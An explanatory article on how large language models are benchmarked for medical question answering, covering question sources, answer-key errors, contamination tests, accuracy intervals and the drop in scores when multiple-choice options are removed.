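# How the reliability of large language models answering medical questions is benchmarked, and why free-text answers given without sources are hard to score

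## What a medical benchmark measures and what makes closed-book answers different

A large language model ("model" for short) is a program that learns from a very large body of text and writes answers by predicting the next piece of text. Many people now ask these models medical questions. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 230 million people a week use ChatGPT for health questions, including ones about insurance and healthy habits as well as symptoms. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed 3,488 US adults. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) reports that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, and 25% use them to work out what is causing their symptoms. Of those who use chatbots for at least one of the eight reasons,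 95% find the information at least somewhat helpful. That figure doesn't show whether the information is correct, and most of the people asking are unable to check.

Researchers use benchmarks to measure how reliably large language models answer medical questions. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed scoring rule, so researchers can compare different models.

### The parts of a benchmark

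A medical benchmark starts with a set of questions. MedQA, one of the standard sets, takes multiple-choice questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination. MedMCQA draws on Indian medical entrance exams. PubMedQA pairs each research question with the abstract of a published study and allows yes, no or maybe as the answer.

A benchmark also sets the form of the answer and a scoring rule that turns it into marks. A model may have to pick a letter or write a free-text answer, meaning an answer in its own words. For multiple choice, a script compares the letter with the answer key. *Beyond Multiple-Choice Accuracy* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the reason exam items became the usual stand-in for medical ability, since a computer can mark thousands of them and nobody involved needs medical training. For free text, the benchmark may include a reference answer that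 its creators hold to be correct, but a person or a program still has to decide whether the model's answer means the same thing.

The last part of a benchmark is the reported score, which is nearly always an average. The most common is accuracy, the share of questions on which the model's answer matches the key. Accuracy doesn't show how serious the errors are. A model that misses ten questions in a hundred scores 90% whether those ten concern the history of anatomy or the maximum dose of a blood thinner.

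The score also depends on seemingly minor details of how replies are processed. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, Hariprasad (2026) tested five small models on MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA, cut every reply off after ten tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and used a script to find the first valid option. One of the models, Meditron-7B, had extra training on medical papers and guidelines but none in following instructions. On PubMedQA, the script found no valid answer in 99% of its replies. The test could not measure what Meditron-7B had learned from its medical training because the scoring method required an ability to follow instructions that the model lacked.

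A benchmark score measures how well a model does with a particular set of questions, answer format and marking method. How far it also measures medical competence is an open question. It is a pressing one for the exam sets, where the strongest models now match or beat experts. *From Small to Large* (2026) lists several other things that could be raising these scores: the multiple-choice format, earlier exposure to the same questions, and the difficulty of the items. Yang and colleagues would still use the exams for screening, and suggest that a model scoring below 60% on MedQA may not merit a clinical evaluation.

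### Answering from memory

In a closed-book test, the model answers from what it learned in training, with no documents, search or tools. With retrieval, by contrast, software fetches documents for the model to use while it answers. Researchers sometimes also state the closed-book restriction in the instructions. For its general-knowledge test, *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) instructs every model to answer "using only your own training-time knowledge" and also withholds search, browsing and retrieval tools.

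Whether a test is closed-book depends on how it is set up, and medical benchmarks include both closed-book tests and tests that supply sources. MedQA is closed-book when the model sees only the question and options. PubMedQA is closer to a reading test when the model is also given the abstract. Some public chatbots can search the web before they reply, and neither OpenAI's figure nor Pew's separates answers based on sources from those given from memory.

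### Four things "reliable" can mean

People may mean quite different things when they ask whether a model is reliable on medical questions, and a model can do well in one sense and badly in another.

In the simplest sense, an answer is reliable if it is correct, meaning that the diagnosis or treatment it gives agrees with medical evidence, or at least with the reference answer.

A stricter requirement is that the answer contain no invented claims. A claim is a single statement that a checker can judge true or false on its own, and factuality is the degree to which medical evidence supports the claims in an answer. A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or has no support. *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities* (2026), a survey of medical reasoning models, lists wrong drug doses, made-up diseases, unsuitable treatments and non-existent research papers as typical hallucinations.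 An answer can name the right treatment and still contain a hallucination later on, which a test that scores only the main recommendation will miss.

A benchmark can also measure stability, which is whether the model gives the same answer when a question is repeated or reworded. Exam-style evaluations often leave this out. *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (2026) cites two earlier evaluations with strong results on medical benchmarks that scored a single pass and did not report variation between runs. Hariprasad measured one kind of variation by wording each question five ways, from formal clinical language to everyday speech. The consistency score is the share of the five replies that match the most frequent reply. If a model picks B four times and D once, it scores 0.8.

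The models' consistency had little to do with their accuracy. Gemma 2, a small Google model, was the most consistent of the five (0.845 to 0.888, depending on the question set) and also the least accurate (33.0% to 43.5%). On 77 of 200 MedQA questions, it gave the same wrong answer to all five wordings. The models tested have two to seven billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary computer, so these percentages can't be assumed to hold for large commercial models. But for those models too, getting the same answer twice is weak evidence that the answer is true.

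The meaning that matters most to a patient is that the answer is safe to act on. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) argues that the danger of an unsupported statement often depends less on whether it is false than on whether somebody could act on it. For example, a wrong dose might harm a patient, while a wrong date for a drug's approval would not. An answer can also be unsafe because of what it leaves out, even if every sentence in it is true.

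### A constructed example

The differences between scoring methods are easiest to see on a single piece of text. The example below is constructed: it comes from no benchmark, and no model produced the answer. The question is:

> A healthy 30-year-old woman who is not pregnant has had burning urination for two days, without fever or back pain. How should she be treated?

The reference answer is:

> Nitrofurantoin for five days.

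The model answer, closed-book and in free text, is:

> This is probably an uncomplicated bladder infection. Nitrofurantoin 100 mg twice a day for five days is a first-choice treatment. Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for three days is an alternative where resistance is low. Cranberry juice will also clear the infection. She should be seen urgently if she develops fever or back pain.

Most of this answer agrees with the European Association of Urology's March 2026 guideline, *EAU Guidelines on Urological Infections*, which has a full version (EAU, 2026) and a pocket version (Bonkat, Kranz and colleagues, 2026). The guideline panel accepts a diagnosis from symptoms alone when the woman has no vaginal discharge. The question doesn't mention discharge, so "probably" is the right word. Nitrofurantoin, an antibiotic for bladder infections, is among the panel's first-line drugs at exactly the dose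 and duration in the answer. A three-day course of trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a combination of two antibiotics, is an alternative where fewer than 20% of local *E. coli* bacteria resist it. The closing advice matters because fever and flank pain suggest that the infection has reached the kidneys, and the panel says not to use nitrofurantoin in that case.

The cranberry sentence is false because of the word "clear". According to the full guideline, the evidence on cranberry products for an acute infection is insufficient, and NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for England, found no evidence on them as a treatment. The pocket guideline does advise telling patients about cranberry for relief of symptoms, with a warning that the evidence is poor and contradictory, so "cranberry may ease the symptoms" would have been defensible.

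The answer also doesn't address whether the woman is allergic to either drug or has reduced kidney function, although both affect whether she can take what it recommends.

### Why an answer like this is hard to score

Similar wording is a poor test of whether an answer is correct. The reference answer, "nitrofurantoin for five days", is four words long and the model's answer is five sentences, so the two will never match as text. A doctor would accept "a five-day course of Macrobid", a brand of nitrofurantoin, though it shares almost no words with the reference. "Nitrofurantoin for nine days" shares three of the four words and is wrong.

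A deeper problem is that the reference answer is only one of several good ones. The EAU panel's first-line list also includes fosfomycin, pivmecillinam and nitroxoline, and the panel recommends discussing non-antibiotic treatment as an option with patients who are not elderly. In the United States, the American Urological Association (AUA) lists trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, nitrofurantoin and fosfomycin as first-line drugs, with the choice depending on local resistance. The recommended duration also varies. The European guideline and a review for US family doctors, *Acute Uncomplicated UTIs in Adults* (2024), give five days for nitrofurantoin, but NICE's *UTI (lower)* (2019) gives three days at the same dose. A benchmark author in London could in good faith write "nitrofurantoin for three days" as the reference, and the model's second sentence would then contradict it.

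The answer also cites no source. When a model works from a retrieved document, a checker can compare the answer with the document. Yang and colleagues describe a common division of hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which contradict the input, and extrinsic ones, which the input can neither confirm nor refute. In a closed-book test the only input is the question, which here contains nothing about antibiotics or cranberries. The checker therefore has to search the literature for every medical claim in the answer, decide which guideline applies, and find out whether it is still current. The wording gives little help in deciding which claims to check most carefully, because the cranberry sentence is as fluent and confident as the two sentences about antibiotics before it. Telling the model to cite its sources does not solve the problem either. Yang and colleagues cite a case in which ChatGPT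 made up article titles and database numbers to support its answers.

An answer can also be accurate but incomplete. Some benchmarks score completeness separately. *HealMed* (2026), a multilingual evaluation, rates it on a five-point scale, and an answer can omit details of the reference and still get full marks if the patient did not need them. Someone must then judge what the patient needed, and doctors could reasonably disagree about whether that includes a warning about kidney function. Nitrofurantoin is unsuitable for people whose kidneys filter poorly. The EAU panel considers it unsuitable below an estimated filtration rate of 30 ml a minute, while NICE recommends it only at 45 or above. One grader might say that "healthy" already rules out kidney disease in a woman of 30. Another might reply that people do not always know they have it, and that the next reader with the same symptoms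 may be 75. Leaving out drug allergies is harder to justify, since healthy people have them too.

There is some reason to expect gaps of this kind in answers from memory. Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *LABEL*, compared how accurately models answer questions about a drug's indications (the conditions it treats) and its contraindications (the conditions that make it dangerous). They turned 600 facts of each type into five-option questions, where guessing would get 20% right, and gave them closed-book to five versions of Qwen2.5, an open model family from 2024, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. From the smallest version to the largest, accuracy rose by 18.3 points on indications but by only 5.0 on contraindications, where it stayed close to guessing.

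Writing about drugs shows the same imbalance. Rayeed and colleagues searched the Wikipedia article and 40 research abstracts for each of 574 drugs and found 29% of the sampled indications but only 16% of the contraindications. US Food and Drug Administration drug labels, which they also searched, cover both kinds of fact about equally. When given a passage stating a contraindication, the models used it as well as they used a stated indication. The researchers' explanation, that safety facts are scarce in the text models learn from, is plausible, but they audited public texts rather than Qwen's training data, and far larger models may have closed much of the gap.

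If some of it persists, it matters for how people write benchmarks. A question that asks only how to treat the woman, with a reference answer that names only a drug and a duration, tests the kind of knowledge these models had but misses the kind they lacked.

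## Choosing the questions and checking the answer key

Most benchmark authors collect existing questions rather than write their own. Their choice of source determines which medical knowledge the benchmark covers, who decided on the correct answers, and how likely the questions are to have appeared in a model's training data.

### Where the questions come from

Benchmark questions most often come from licensing exams, as MedQA's do. Each of MedQA's 1,273 test questions describes a patient and asks for the diagnosis or the next step, with four options. Examiners have already written the questions and recorded the answers, and human scores exist for comparison (60% is a pass, and the usual figure for experts is 87%). However, as Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, exam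 questions are written on the assumption that the supplied information is enough to choose an answer, while a real patient's records may not contain enough to decide.

The entrance-exam questions in MedMCQA are shorter, and each tests a single fact from one of 21 subjects. Nananukul and Kejriwal ran fourteen models on four question sets in September 2026 for *From Small to Large*. The best model scored 83.8% on MedMCQA, below the 90% recorded for experts, although the same models had comfortably passed the expert mark on MedQA.

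Exam-preparation banks are similar to the licensing exams. MedBullets contains clinical cases for people revising for the later stages of the US exam. It is harder than MedQA, and every model in the September tests scored 5.5 to 16.2 points lower on it. But it has only 303 questions, so each is worth a third of a point, and ten pairs have the same question text.

PubMedQA takes its questions from research papers, and expert annotators answered each of the 500 test questions by reading the paper's abstract. If a tester withholds the abstract to make the test closed-book, the model has to guess what that one study concluded, and it can be marked wrong for giving the answer that most other evidence supports.

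Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026) built *LiveMedBench*, a benchmark that grows every week, from 2,756 cases that people had posted for advice on four medical websites, 1,568 in English and 1,188 in Chinese. One of the sites, iCliniq, is a telemedicine service where patients write to doctors, and another is a forum where medical students and doctors discuss cases. The researchers kept text-only threads posted since January 2023 in which a verified physician had replied. Language models then extracted the patient's story, the question and the physician's advice, compared the advice with guidelines and research papers, and discarded any case where the evidence contradicted it. The remaining advice serves as the reference answer. Two physicians reviewed 50 of the cases and approved the advice in about 98% of them. These questions are closer to what people ask a chatbot than exam questions are, but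 the reference answer often rests on advice to a patient whom the doctor never examined.

Published case reports are another source of real patient cases. *LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) turns 1,407 recent reports into 6,605 questions with ten options each. The questions for a case follow the patient from the first visit to long-term care, and the model sees the scans and lab tables. Hospital records are more direct evidence of how care goes, but a model can answer questions about a record only if it has the record. *ClinicalBench* (2026), which draws on the hospital database MIMIC-IV, therefore tests retrieval rather than memory.

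| Question set | First published | Size | Format | Who decided the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 2021 | 1,273 test questions | Four options | US licensing exam |
| MedMCQA | 2022 | 1,000 questions in the usual sample | Four options | Indian entrance exams |
| PubMedQA | 2019 | 500 test questions | Yes, no or maybe | Expert annotators reading the abstract |
| MedBullets | 2024 | 303 questions | Four or five options | Writers of the question bank |
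| LiveMedBench | 2026 | 2,756 cases | Free text | Verified physicians replying online |
| LiveClin | 2026 | 1,407 cases, 6,605 questions | Ten options | Case report, with questions written by a model and checked by physicians |

A large question set can contain many questions that don't help compare models. Nananukul and Kejriwal based most of their analysis on twelve of the models, a smaller and a larger one from each of six developers. All twelve correctly answered the same 1,448 of the 3,076 questions, so nearly half the set did not help distinguish the weakest model from the strongest.

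### Wrong and ambiguous keys

When the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly loses marks. For *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), which introduced a medical version of Google's Gemini, raters relabelled the whole MedQA test set. Based on votes by three-person committees, the researchers estimated that 2.9% of the questions had a wrong answer in the key and 3.8% were missing information, such as a figure or a lab result. A disproportionate share of the medical model's mistakes were on these questions.

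An error rate of 2.9% is about 37 questions, which hardly mattered when models scored 60%. It matters now that the best model Freyer and colleagues tested in October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, has scored 96.86% on MedQA. If the relabelling is about right, a model that answered every question correctly would score around 97%, because the key would mark some of its correct answers wrong. A score well above that would be better evidence that the model had learned the key than that it had learned more medicine.

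Relabelling a whole test set takes a lot of expert time. It is quicker to look for possible errors in the answer key among the questions that every model gets wrong. In *From Small to Large*, all twelve models missed 107 of the 3,076 questions, and on 94 of these at least eight models chose the same alternative to the key's answer. The misses were most frequent in PubMedQA (42 of 500 questions) and MedMCQA (48 of 1,000), and rare in MedQA (12 of 1,273).

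Most of them fit one of three patterns. Some MedMCQA options contain garbled text, such as "All buccal cusp are fo same size". In other questions, the most natural reading leads to the answer the models chose. And some PubMedQA keys depend on whether a qualified finding counts as yes or maybe. One PubMedQA question asks whether the Barthel index, a score of how well a stroke patient manages daily tasks, is an adequate outcome measure on its own. The key is yes, but all twelve models answered no.

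When eight or more models from different companies agree on an answer that contradicts the key, that is a good reason to review the key but not enough to justify changing it, because models learn from much the same text and can pick up the same mistake. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik (2026) gave 100 genetics questions to five leading models in English and Turkish. Five questions drew two or more errors, and on each of the five, every model that went wrong chose the same wrong option.

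Nananukul and Kejriwal's own review used another model, Claude Opus 5.5, to audit 612 questions: the 107 that all twelve models had missed, 445 on which the four leading models disagreed, and 60 that every model had solved. The auditor saw the question, the options and the key but none of the models' answers, and it had to choose its own answer before rating the key. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, re-examined the auditor's 136 objections and upheld 125. Of these, 65 were to questions that every model had missed and 60 to questions on which the leading models disagreed. None were to questions that every model had solved.

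Most of the 125 objections are about ambiguity. The auditor rated 22 keys as plainly wrong and three as outdated. It rated 63 questions as ambiguous or flawed, and in the other 37 it rated a different option as equally defensible. The bladder-infection question would belong to this last group if an exam offered both "nitrofurantoin for three days" and "nitrofurantoin for five days", because English and European guidelines differ on the duration.

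No clinician has adjudicated these verdicts, and a model auditing other models may make the same mistakes they do. The figure of 125 out of 612 is not an error rate for the benchmarks, because the audit concentrated on difficult questions. Removing all 125 questions with doubtful keys raised every model's score by two to three points but did not change the ranking, apart from breaking one tie. The four leading models were within a point of each other on MedQA, so a gap of that size is very little evidence that one of them is better than another.

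Answer keys that software derives from hospital records can be far worse. One emergency physician reviewed the reference answers to 120 questions from *ClinicalBench*, most of them twice, and rated 44% fully correct, 29.5% wrong and 19.5% in need of revision. The software had confused drugs ordered during a hospital stay with drugs prescribed at discharge, and it had often taken "history of" a disease to mean that the patient no longer had it. When the automatic scorer rejected an answer that the physician considered good, a faulty reference answer was the cause 63% of the time. This is one physician's judgment of one benchmark, but similar mistakes would be easy to make elsewhere.

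### Questions with a missing picture

Exam questions often come with a photograph, scan or chart, which text-only benchmarks usually leave out. For *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), a practising physician read samples from several question sets and found some questions that nobody could answer as written. One MedQA question about a young woman embarrassed by the look of her nails refers to a photograph that isn't in the dataset, then asks what else the doctor is likely to find. Some MedMCQA questions are missing text. One asks for the right blade angle for scaling teeth, but its four options are just the letters A, B, C and D. Another asks for the concentration of an eye drop and gives four numbers without units. Warner and colleagues present these as examples and don't estimate how common such questions are.

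Freyer and colleagues tried to measure how missing images affect scores. They ran 28 model configurations on MedQA, closed-book and without images, and flagged 108 of the 1,273 questions as possibly depending on a missing image. They flagged these after seeing the results and did not review whether each image was necessary. Leaving out the 108 questions changed accuracy by between −0.04 and +1.08 points, depending on the model. The effect may be small partly because many of the flagged questions can be answered from the text, which would fit the lower figure of 3.8% from the Google relabelling.

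GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy with and without the 108 flagged questions implies that it answered 104 of them correctly. The written description was surely enough for some, and the options may have given away the answer to others. The remaining possibility is that the model had seen some of the questions before, with or without their pictures.

### Questions the model has seen before

Contamination is the presence of benchmark questions in a model's training data. It can happen in many ways, since the medical sets are public, many websites copy them, and MedQA includes 10,178 questions intended for training. Developers rarely disclose their training data, so outsiders have to look for signs of memorization in a model's output.

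Models can memorise such material. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) reports that models with extra training on medical question sets could regenerate 14% to 21% of the answer options that researchers had removed. The researchers knew that these models had been trained on the questions, but it is much harder to tell whether a commercial model's training data accidentally included them.

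Nananukul and Kejriwal hid the question and showed the model only the four answer options, with a hint about whether they came from a licensing or an entrance exam. The model had to write the question that the options belonged to. A judge model, a language model that grades the output of others, decided whether the new question tested the same knowledge as the original. They ran the test on 2,576 questions and left out PubMedQA, whose options are always yes, no and maybe.

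The two strongest models reconstructed about a quarter of the questions (26.8% and 25.9%), and the weakest reconstructed 9.3%. Models that reconstructed more also scored higher on the exams. Averaged over the twelve models, accuracy was 88.4% on questions a model could reconstruct and 81.0% on those it could not. Taken alone, these figures look like strong evidence of contamination.

There is an innocent explanation, however. If the four options are nitrofurantoin for five days, intravenous ceftriaxone, cranberry juice and no treatment, a doctor who had never seen the exam could guess that the question is about a woman with a simple bladder infection. Stronger models would be better at this kind of guessing, just as they are better at answering.

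The researchers' own controls suggest that the models inferred the questions rather than remembered them. Claude Opus 5.5 read 120 accepted reconstructions in two independent runs. Both runs rated 107 of them as inferable from the options and standard textbook associations, and neither found any that repeated a distinctive detail of the original. This control is weaker than it seems, because the models that wrote the reconstructions had been told to keep the question minimal and not to invent patient details.

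A second control tested whether the models could recall the exact wording of the questions. The researchers gave each model the first half of each of 180 longer questions and asked for the rest. One version of the prompt named the dataset and asked for the ending exactly as it appears there, while the other described the text only as a medical exam question. A model that had memorised the dataset should do better when the prompt names it. The overlap with the true ending was practically the same in both versions, 22.4 against 22.3 on a scale of 100. Near-verbatim endings appeared in 10 of 2,160 attempts with the name and 4 of 2,160 without it.

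Another, simpler cause of the gap in accuracy is that easy questions are easier both to answer and to reconstruct. When Nananukul and Kejriwal compared different models on the same question, the link between reconstructing it and answering it correctly disappeared. So the figure of a quarter is not a contamination rate, and there is no sign that the models reproduce these exams from memory. But the controls can't rule out that a model has memorized which answer goes with a question without being able to reproduce the text, which would be enough to raise its multiple-choice score.

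Another approach is to compare published questions with new ones. Gündoğdu Öğütlü and colleagues took 50 genetics questions from a published revision book and wrote another 50 themselves. Accuracy on the new questions was 1.4 points lower, a difference statistically within the five-point margin they had set in advance as negligible. But the five models made only 23 errors in 1,000 answers, so the study could have missed a modest advantage from having memorized the published questions.

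LiveMedBench leaves much more room for a difference to appear, since the best model on it, GPT-5.2, scored only 39.2%. Yan and colleagues scored 38 models on all the cases, then on only those posted after each model's training cutoff, the date its training text ends. Where a developer had not disclosed the cutoff, they used the release date. On the newer cases, 32 models scored lower, and the largest fall was 3.99 points, for the Chinese model Kimi K2. Because the full set includes the newer cases, the gap between older and newer cases is somewhat larger than these figures.

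A model may do worse on recent cases because it saw the older ones in training, because medicine has changed since then, or because the recent cases happen to be harder. Yan and colleagues take the falls in scores as confirmation that contamination is a widespread risk, but the other two explanations are also possible. The fact that 32 models scored lower doesn't settle the matter, since they were answering many of the same cases and a harder batch would lower all their scores.

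In one experiment, the researchers gave six models the cases from January 2026, first closed-book and then with retrieved medical documents. All six improved with the documents, though by very different amounts, which suggests that missing knowledge explains part of the fall. Qwen3-14B had dropped from 15.5% on the full set to 8.7% on the January cases, and the documents brought it back to 15.5%. GPT-5.2 had dropped from 39.2% to 36.8% and recovered only to 37.2%. The researchers did not test whether documents would have helped just as much on the older cases, so even Qwen3-14B's full recovery does not prove that its problem was outdated knowledge.

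Wang and colleagues found a larger gap with LiveClin. GPT-5 scored 45.0% on cases from before its cutoff and nearly ten points lower on cases from after it. They attribute the drop to a combination of contamination and outdated knowledge, but do not separate the two.

### New questions, private questions and checked keys

The most direct remedy for contamination is to keep adding questions and to date them. Wang and colleagues update LiveClin twice a year, and LiveMedBench adds new cases every week. Nananukul and Kejriwal recommend that benchmarks report scores separately for questions published after a model's cutoff. This matters even for "live" benchmarks, because their older questions may predate the cutoff. The first LiveClin cases are from early 2025, so a model with training data from 2026 may well have been trained on the reports behind them. Replacing questions also makes scores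 from different years harder to compare, because they come from different tests.

Private test sets avoid some of that. The answers to MedMCQA's official test questions are private, and submissions are scored through a leaderboard. Many researchers find this inconvenient and instead use the validation questions, whose answers are public, as Nananukul and Kejriwal did. NOHARM, a benchmark that scores answers by the harm they could do, also has a private test set. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check the answer key. Researchers found the errors in MedQA and MedMCQA because anyone can download the questions.

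Review by clinicians is slow but affordable. For LiveClin, one language model wrote the questions and another removed the weakest, leaving 1,869 cases. Then 239 physicians checked every question, with senior physicians inspecting their colleagues' work, and passed 1,822 cases. The inspectors disagreed with the first reviewer in 8.7% of cases, and the pairs resolved all their disagreements within two rounds. The whole process took 1,772 hours and cost about $42,300, or roughly $23 for each case that passed. The physicians checked that each answer matched the published report and followed from the information given. But a report records what one medical team did, and another treatment may have been just as good.

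Reviewers also need a better option than deleting bad questions. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes an audit of MedCalc-Bench, a set of medical calculation questions, some of which could not be answered from the patient note. It proposes keeping those questions and changing their answer key to "not available", so that a model earns the mark by declining to answer. The nail question that lacks its photograph could stay in MedQA with the same change.

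For ambiguous questions, Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest answer keys that accept more than one defensible answer. They also suggest running the reconstruction test on new questions before release and rewriting any that several models can reconstruct. Their control results suggest this would be useful mostly for catching options that give the question away. Accepting both three days and five would fix the bladder-infection question, as would stating which country the woman lives in.

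## Scoring multiple-choice answers, and what happens when the options are removed

Accuracy on a multiple-choice benchmark is easy to calculate, but how a tester collects and reads the replies can change it by more than the differences between leading models' scores.

### From a reply to a score

Freyer and colleagues followed a fairly typical procedure in their October 2026 run on MedQA. Each request contained one question and its four options in the original order, with no earlier conversation. They told the model to end its answer with a short record containing a single letter from A to D, and a script read only that record.

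The wording of the prompt can greatly affect a model's score. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) re-examined an earlier benchmark of five-option Polish exams. Its prompt ended with a sample reply, "Correct answer is B", and models tended to favour whichever letter the sample contained. The researchers removed the sample and, where they could, used software that let a model produce only permitted answers. Meditron3-70B's average rose from 16.8% to 55.8%. On the English version of the final exam for medical graduates, Qwen3.5-9B rose from 2.4% to 78.5%. Random guessing would score about 20%, so the 2.4% can't reflect the model's medical knowledge. The score of the strongest model they tested, Qwen3.5-122B, barely changed, from 75.8% to 75.1%.

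A tester also needs a rule for replies that contain no usable letter. Freyer and colleagues repeated a failed request up to ten times and stopped at the first readable answer, right or wrong. If none came, they counted the question as wrong. In the main run, 240 requests failed at first, and 225 of them produced a readable answer on a retry. The other 15 ended in twelve truncated replies and three refusals. Retries raised the score of GLM-5, an open Chinese model, from 89.71% to 94.97%. Scoring the first attempt is closer to what a user experiences, while scoring the first readable answer is a better measure of what the model knows. Either rule is defensible if it is applied to every model in the comparison.

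### How precise an accuracy score is

In the September 2026 tests for *From Small to Large*, GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus each answered 1,205 of the 1,273 MedQA questions correctly (94.66%). Those questions are a sample of the many that examiners could have written, and a different sample would have given a slightly different score. A 95% interval expresses that uncertainty. If researchers drew many such samples and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's underlying accuracy.

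The simplest formula for the 95% confidence interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n the number of questions. Here the square root is √(0.9466 × 0.0534/1,273) = 0.0063, which gives a half-width of 0.0124 and an interval from 93.4% to 95.9%. This formula is slightly inaccurate when p is near 100%, and most of these studies use the Wilson interval instead. With z = 1.96, its centre is (p + z²/2n)/(1 + z²/n), or 94.5%, and its half-width is z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)/(1 + z²/n), or 1.24 points, so it runs from 93.3% to 95.8%.

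DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 94.42%, three questions behind the two leaders, with an interval of 93.0% to 95.6%. This is not good evidence that it is weaker than they are. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many questions, about 5,100.

When two models have answered the same questions, it is better to look only at the questions that one got right and the other got wrong than to compare the models' intervals. Freyer and colleagues did this for two "decision models", which return a choice with probabilities instead of writing text. GPT-6 Luna Decisions beat JEV 1.13 by 0.79 percentage points. Luna alone was right on 70 questions and JEV alone on 60. If the two models were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur about two times in five, so this lead is not good evidence that Luna is better.

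Freyer and colleagues also ran 15 configurations of generative models, the ordinary kind that write text. A configuration is a model with a particular reasoning setting, which controls how much it works through a problem before answering. Their scores ranged from 78.32% to 96.86%. These are some of them:

| Model and reasoning setting | Correct of 1,273 | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
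| GPT-6.1 Sol, low | 1,233 | 96.86% | 95.75–97.68% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 1,232 | 96.78% | 95.66–97.62% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, low | 1,216 | 95.52% | 94.24–96.53% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, low | 1,211 | 95.13% | 93.81–96.18% |
| Kimi K2.5, reasoning on | 1,203 | 94.50% | 93.11–95.62% |
| Qwen3.8 Max, low | 1,141 | 89.63% | 87.84–91.19% |
| Kimi K2.5, reasoning off | 1,082 | 85.00% | 82.93–86.85% |
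| Mistral Medium 3.5, none | 997 | 78.32% | 75.97–80.50% |

The top two differ by one question, and the intervals of six configurations overlap with that of GPT-6.1 Sol. The results can be used to distinguish a model scoring in the mid-90s from one in the 80s, but not to rank the leaders. The intervals also account only for chance in which questions were in the test, not for wrong answer keys or questions the model had already seen.

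In 2022, the best specially trained system scored 50.3% on MedQA, and OpenAI's Codex scored 60.2%, just over the human pass mark. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 86.1% and Google's Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5%, both close to the expert score.

### The same questions without the options

People who ask a chatbot about their symptoms don't supply four possible answers. Nananukul and Kejriwal therefore tested how much the options contribute by giving the same twelve models 2,576 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets, with and without the options. They left out PubMedQA because hiding "yes, no or maybe" doesn't change the task.

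Each model received the question without the options and wrote its own answer. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 5, then compared that answer with the correct option, given the question and the option's text but not its letter, and decided whether the two were the same. The judge was not one of the models being tested, and its instructions stayed the same throughout.

Accuracy fell for all twelve models, from an average of 82.3% to 50.9%, a drop of 31.3 points before rounding. The drop was 28.7 points on MedQA, 28.4 on MedBullets and 35.6 on MedMCQA. Resampling the questions gave a 95% interval of 30.1 to 32.6 points for the average drop, so the particular choice of questions explains very little of it.

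The table gives the results for six of the models. The last two columns are averages calculated from the study's recorded totals, and they count both the question and the reply. The totals with options also include PubMedQA.

| Model | Accuracy with options | Accuracy without options | Fall in points | Tokens per question with options | Tokens per question without options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
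| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.8% | 65.9% | 23.9 | 1,600 | 490 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 89.6% | 60.7% | 28.9 | 2,600 | 1,950 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 30.1% | 32.6 | 1,700 | 390 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 83.3% | 46.5% | 36.8 | 5,700 | 530 |
| MedGemma 27B | 86.1% | 48.5% | 37.6 | 1,600 | 180 |
| MedGemma 4B | 78.8% | 38.8% | 40.0 | 1,800 | 210 |

Removing the options also changed the ranking of the models. MedGemma 27B scored 8.7 points higher than GPT-OSS 20B with the options and 1.4 points lower without them. On average, each developer's larger model led its smaller one by 10.1 points with the options and 13.4 points without them.

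The two MedGemma models, which Google gave extra medical training, had the largest drops. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medically trained models rely more on the options than general models do. Two models from one family are weak evidence for that, and on MedBullets alone MedGemma 4B's drop of 28.4 points was about average.

### Checking the judge

If the judge was too strict, grading explains part of the fall. Nananukul and Kejriwal asked an independent expert, a licensed veterinarian, to review 50 of the judge's verdicts on free-text answers, half of them acceptances and half rejections. The veterinarian agreed with 49 and called one acceptance borderline because the model had answered "DNA damage" where the answer key specified breaks in double-stranded DNA. In the easy cases, the judge accepted all 3,892 answers that repeated the correct option word for word and rejected all 482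 that repeated a wrong one.

This check is reassuring but limited. The reviewer wasn't a physician and saw the judge's verdict and reason before giving an opinion, which makes agreement more likely. The sample was also small. The reviewer found no mistakes among the 25 rejections, but the Wilson interval still allows an error rate of up to 13%. The judge rejected about half of all answers, so an error rate that high would account for six or seven of the 31 points.

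Nananukul and Kejriwal write that they checked their grading rubric against a more lenient one, and they list both among the files in their public archive. But neither the paper nor its supplement gives the models' accuracy under the lenient rubric, so the reader can't tell how much of the fall in accuracy would remain under more lenient grading.

### Smaller falls in other experiments

*ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 1,035 cases. Each case gave the clinical findings over several turns, then asked for a diagnosis. Average accuracy was 76.9% with answer options and 57.0% without them, a fall of about 20 points. The fall ranged from 14.1 points on cases from MedMCQA to 35.4 on a public set of skin cases.

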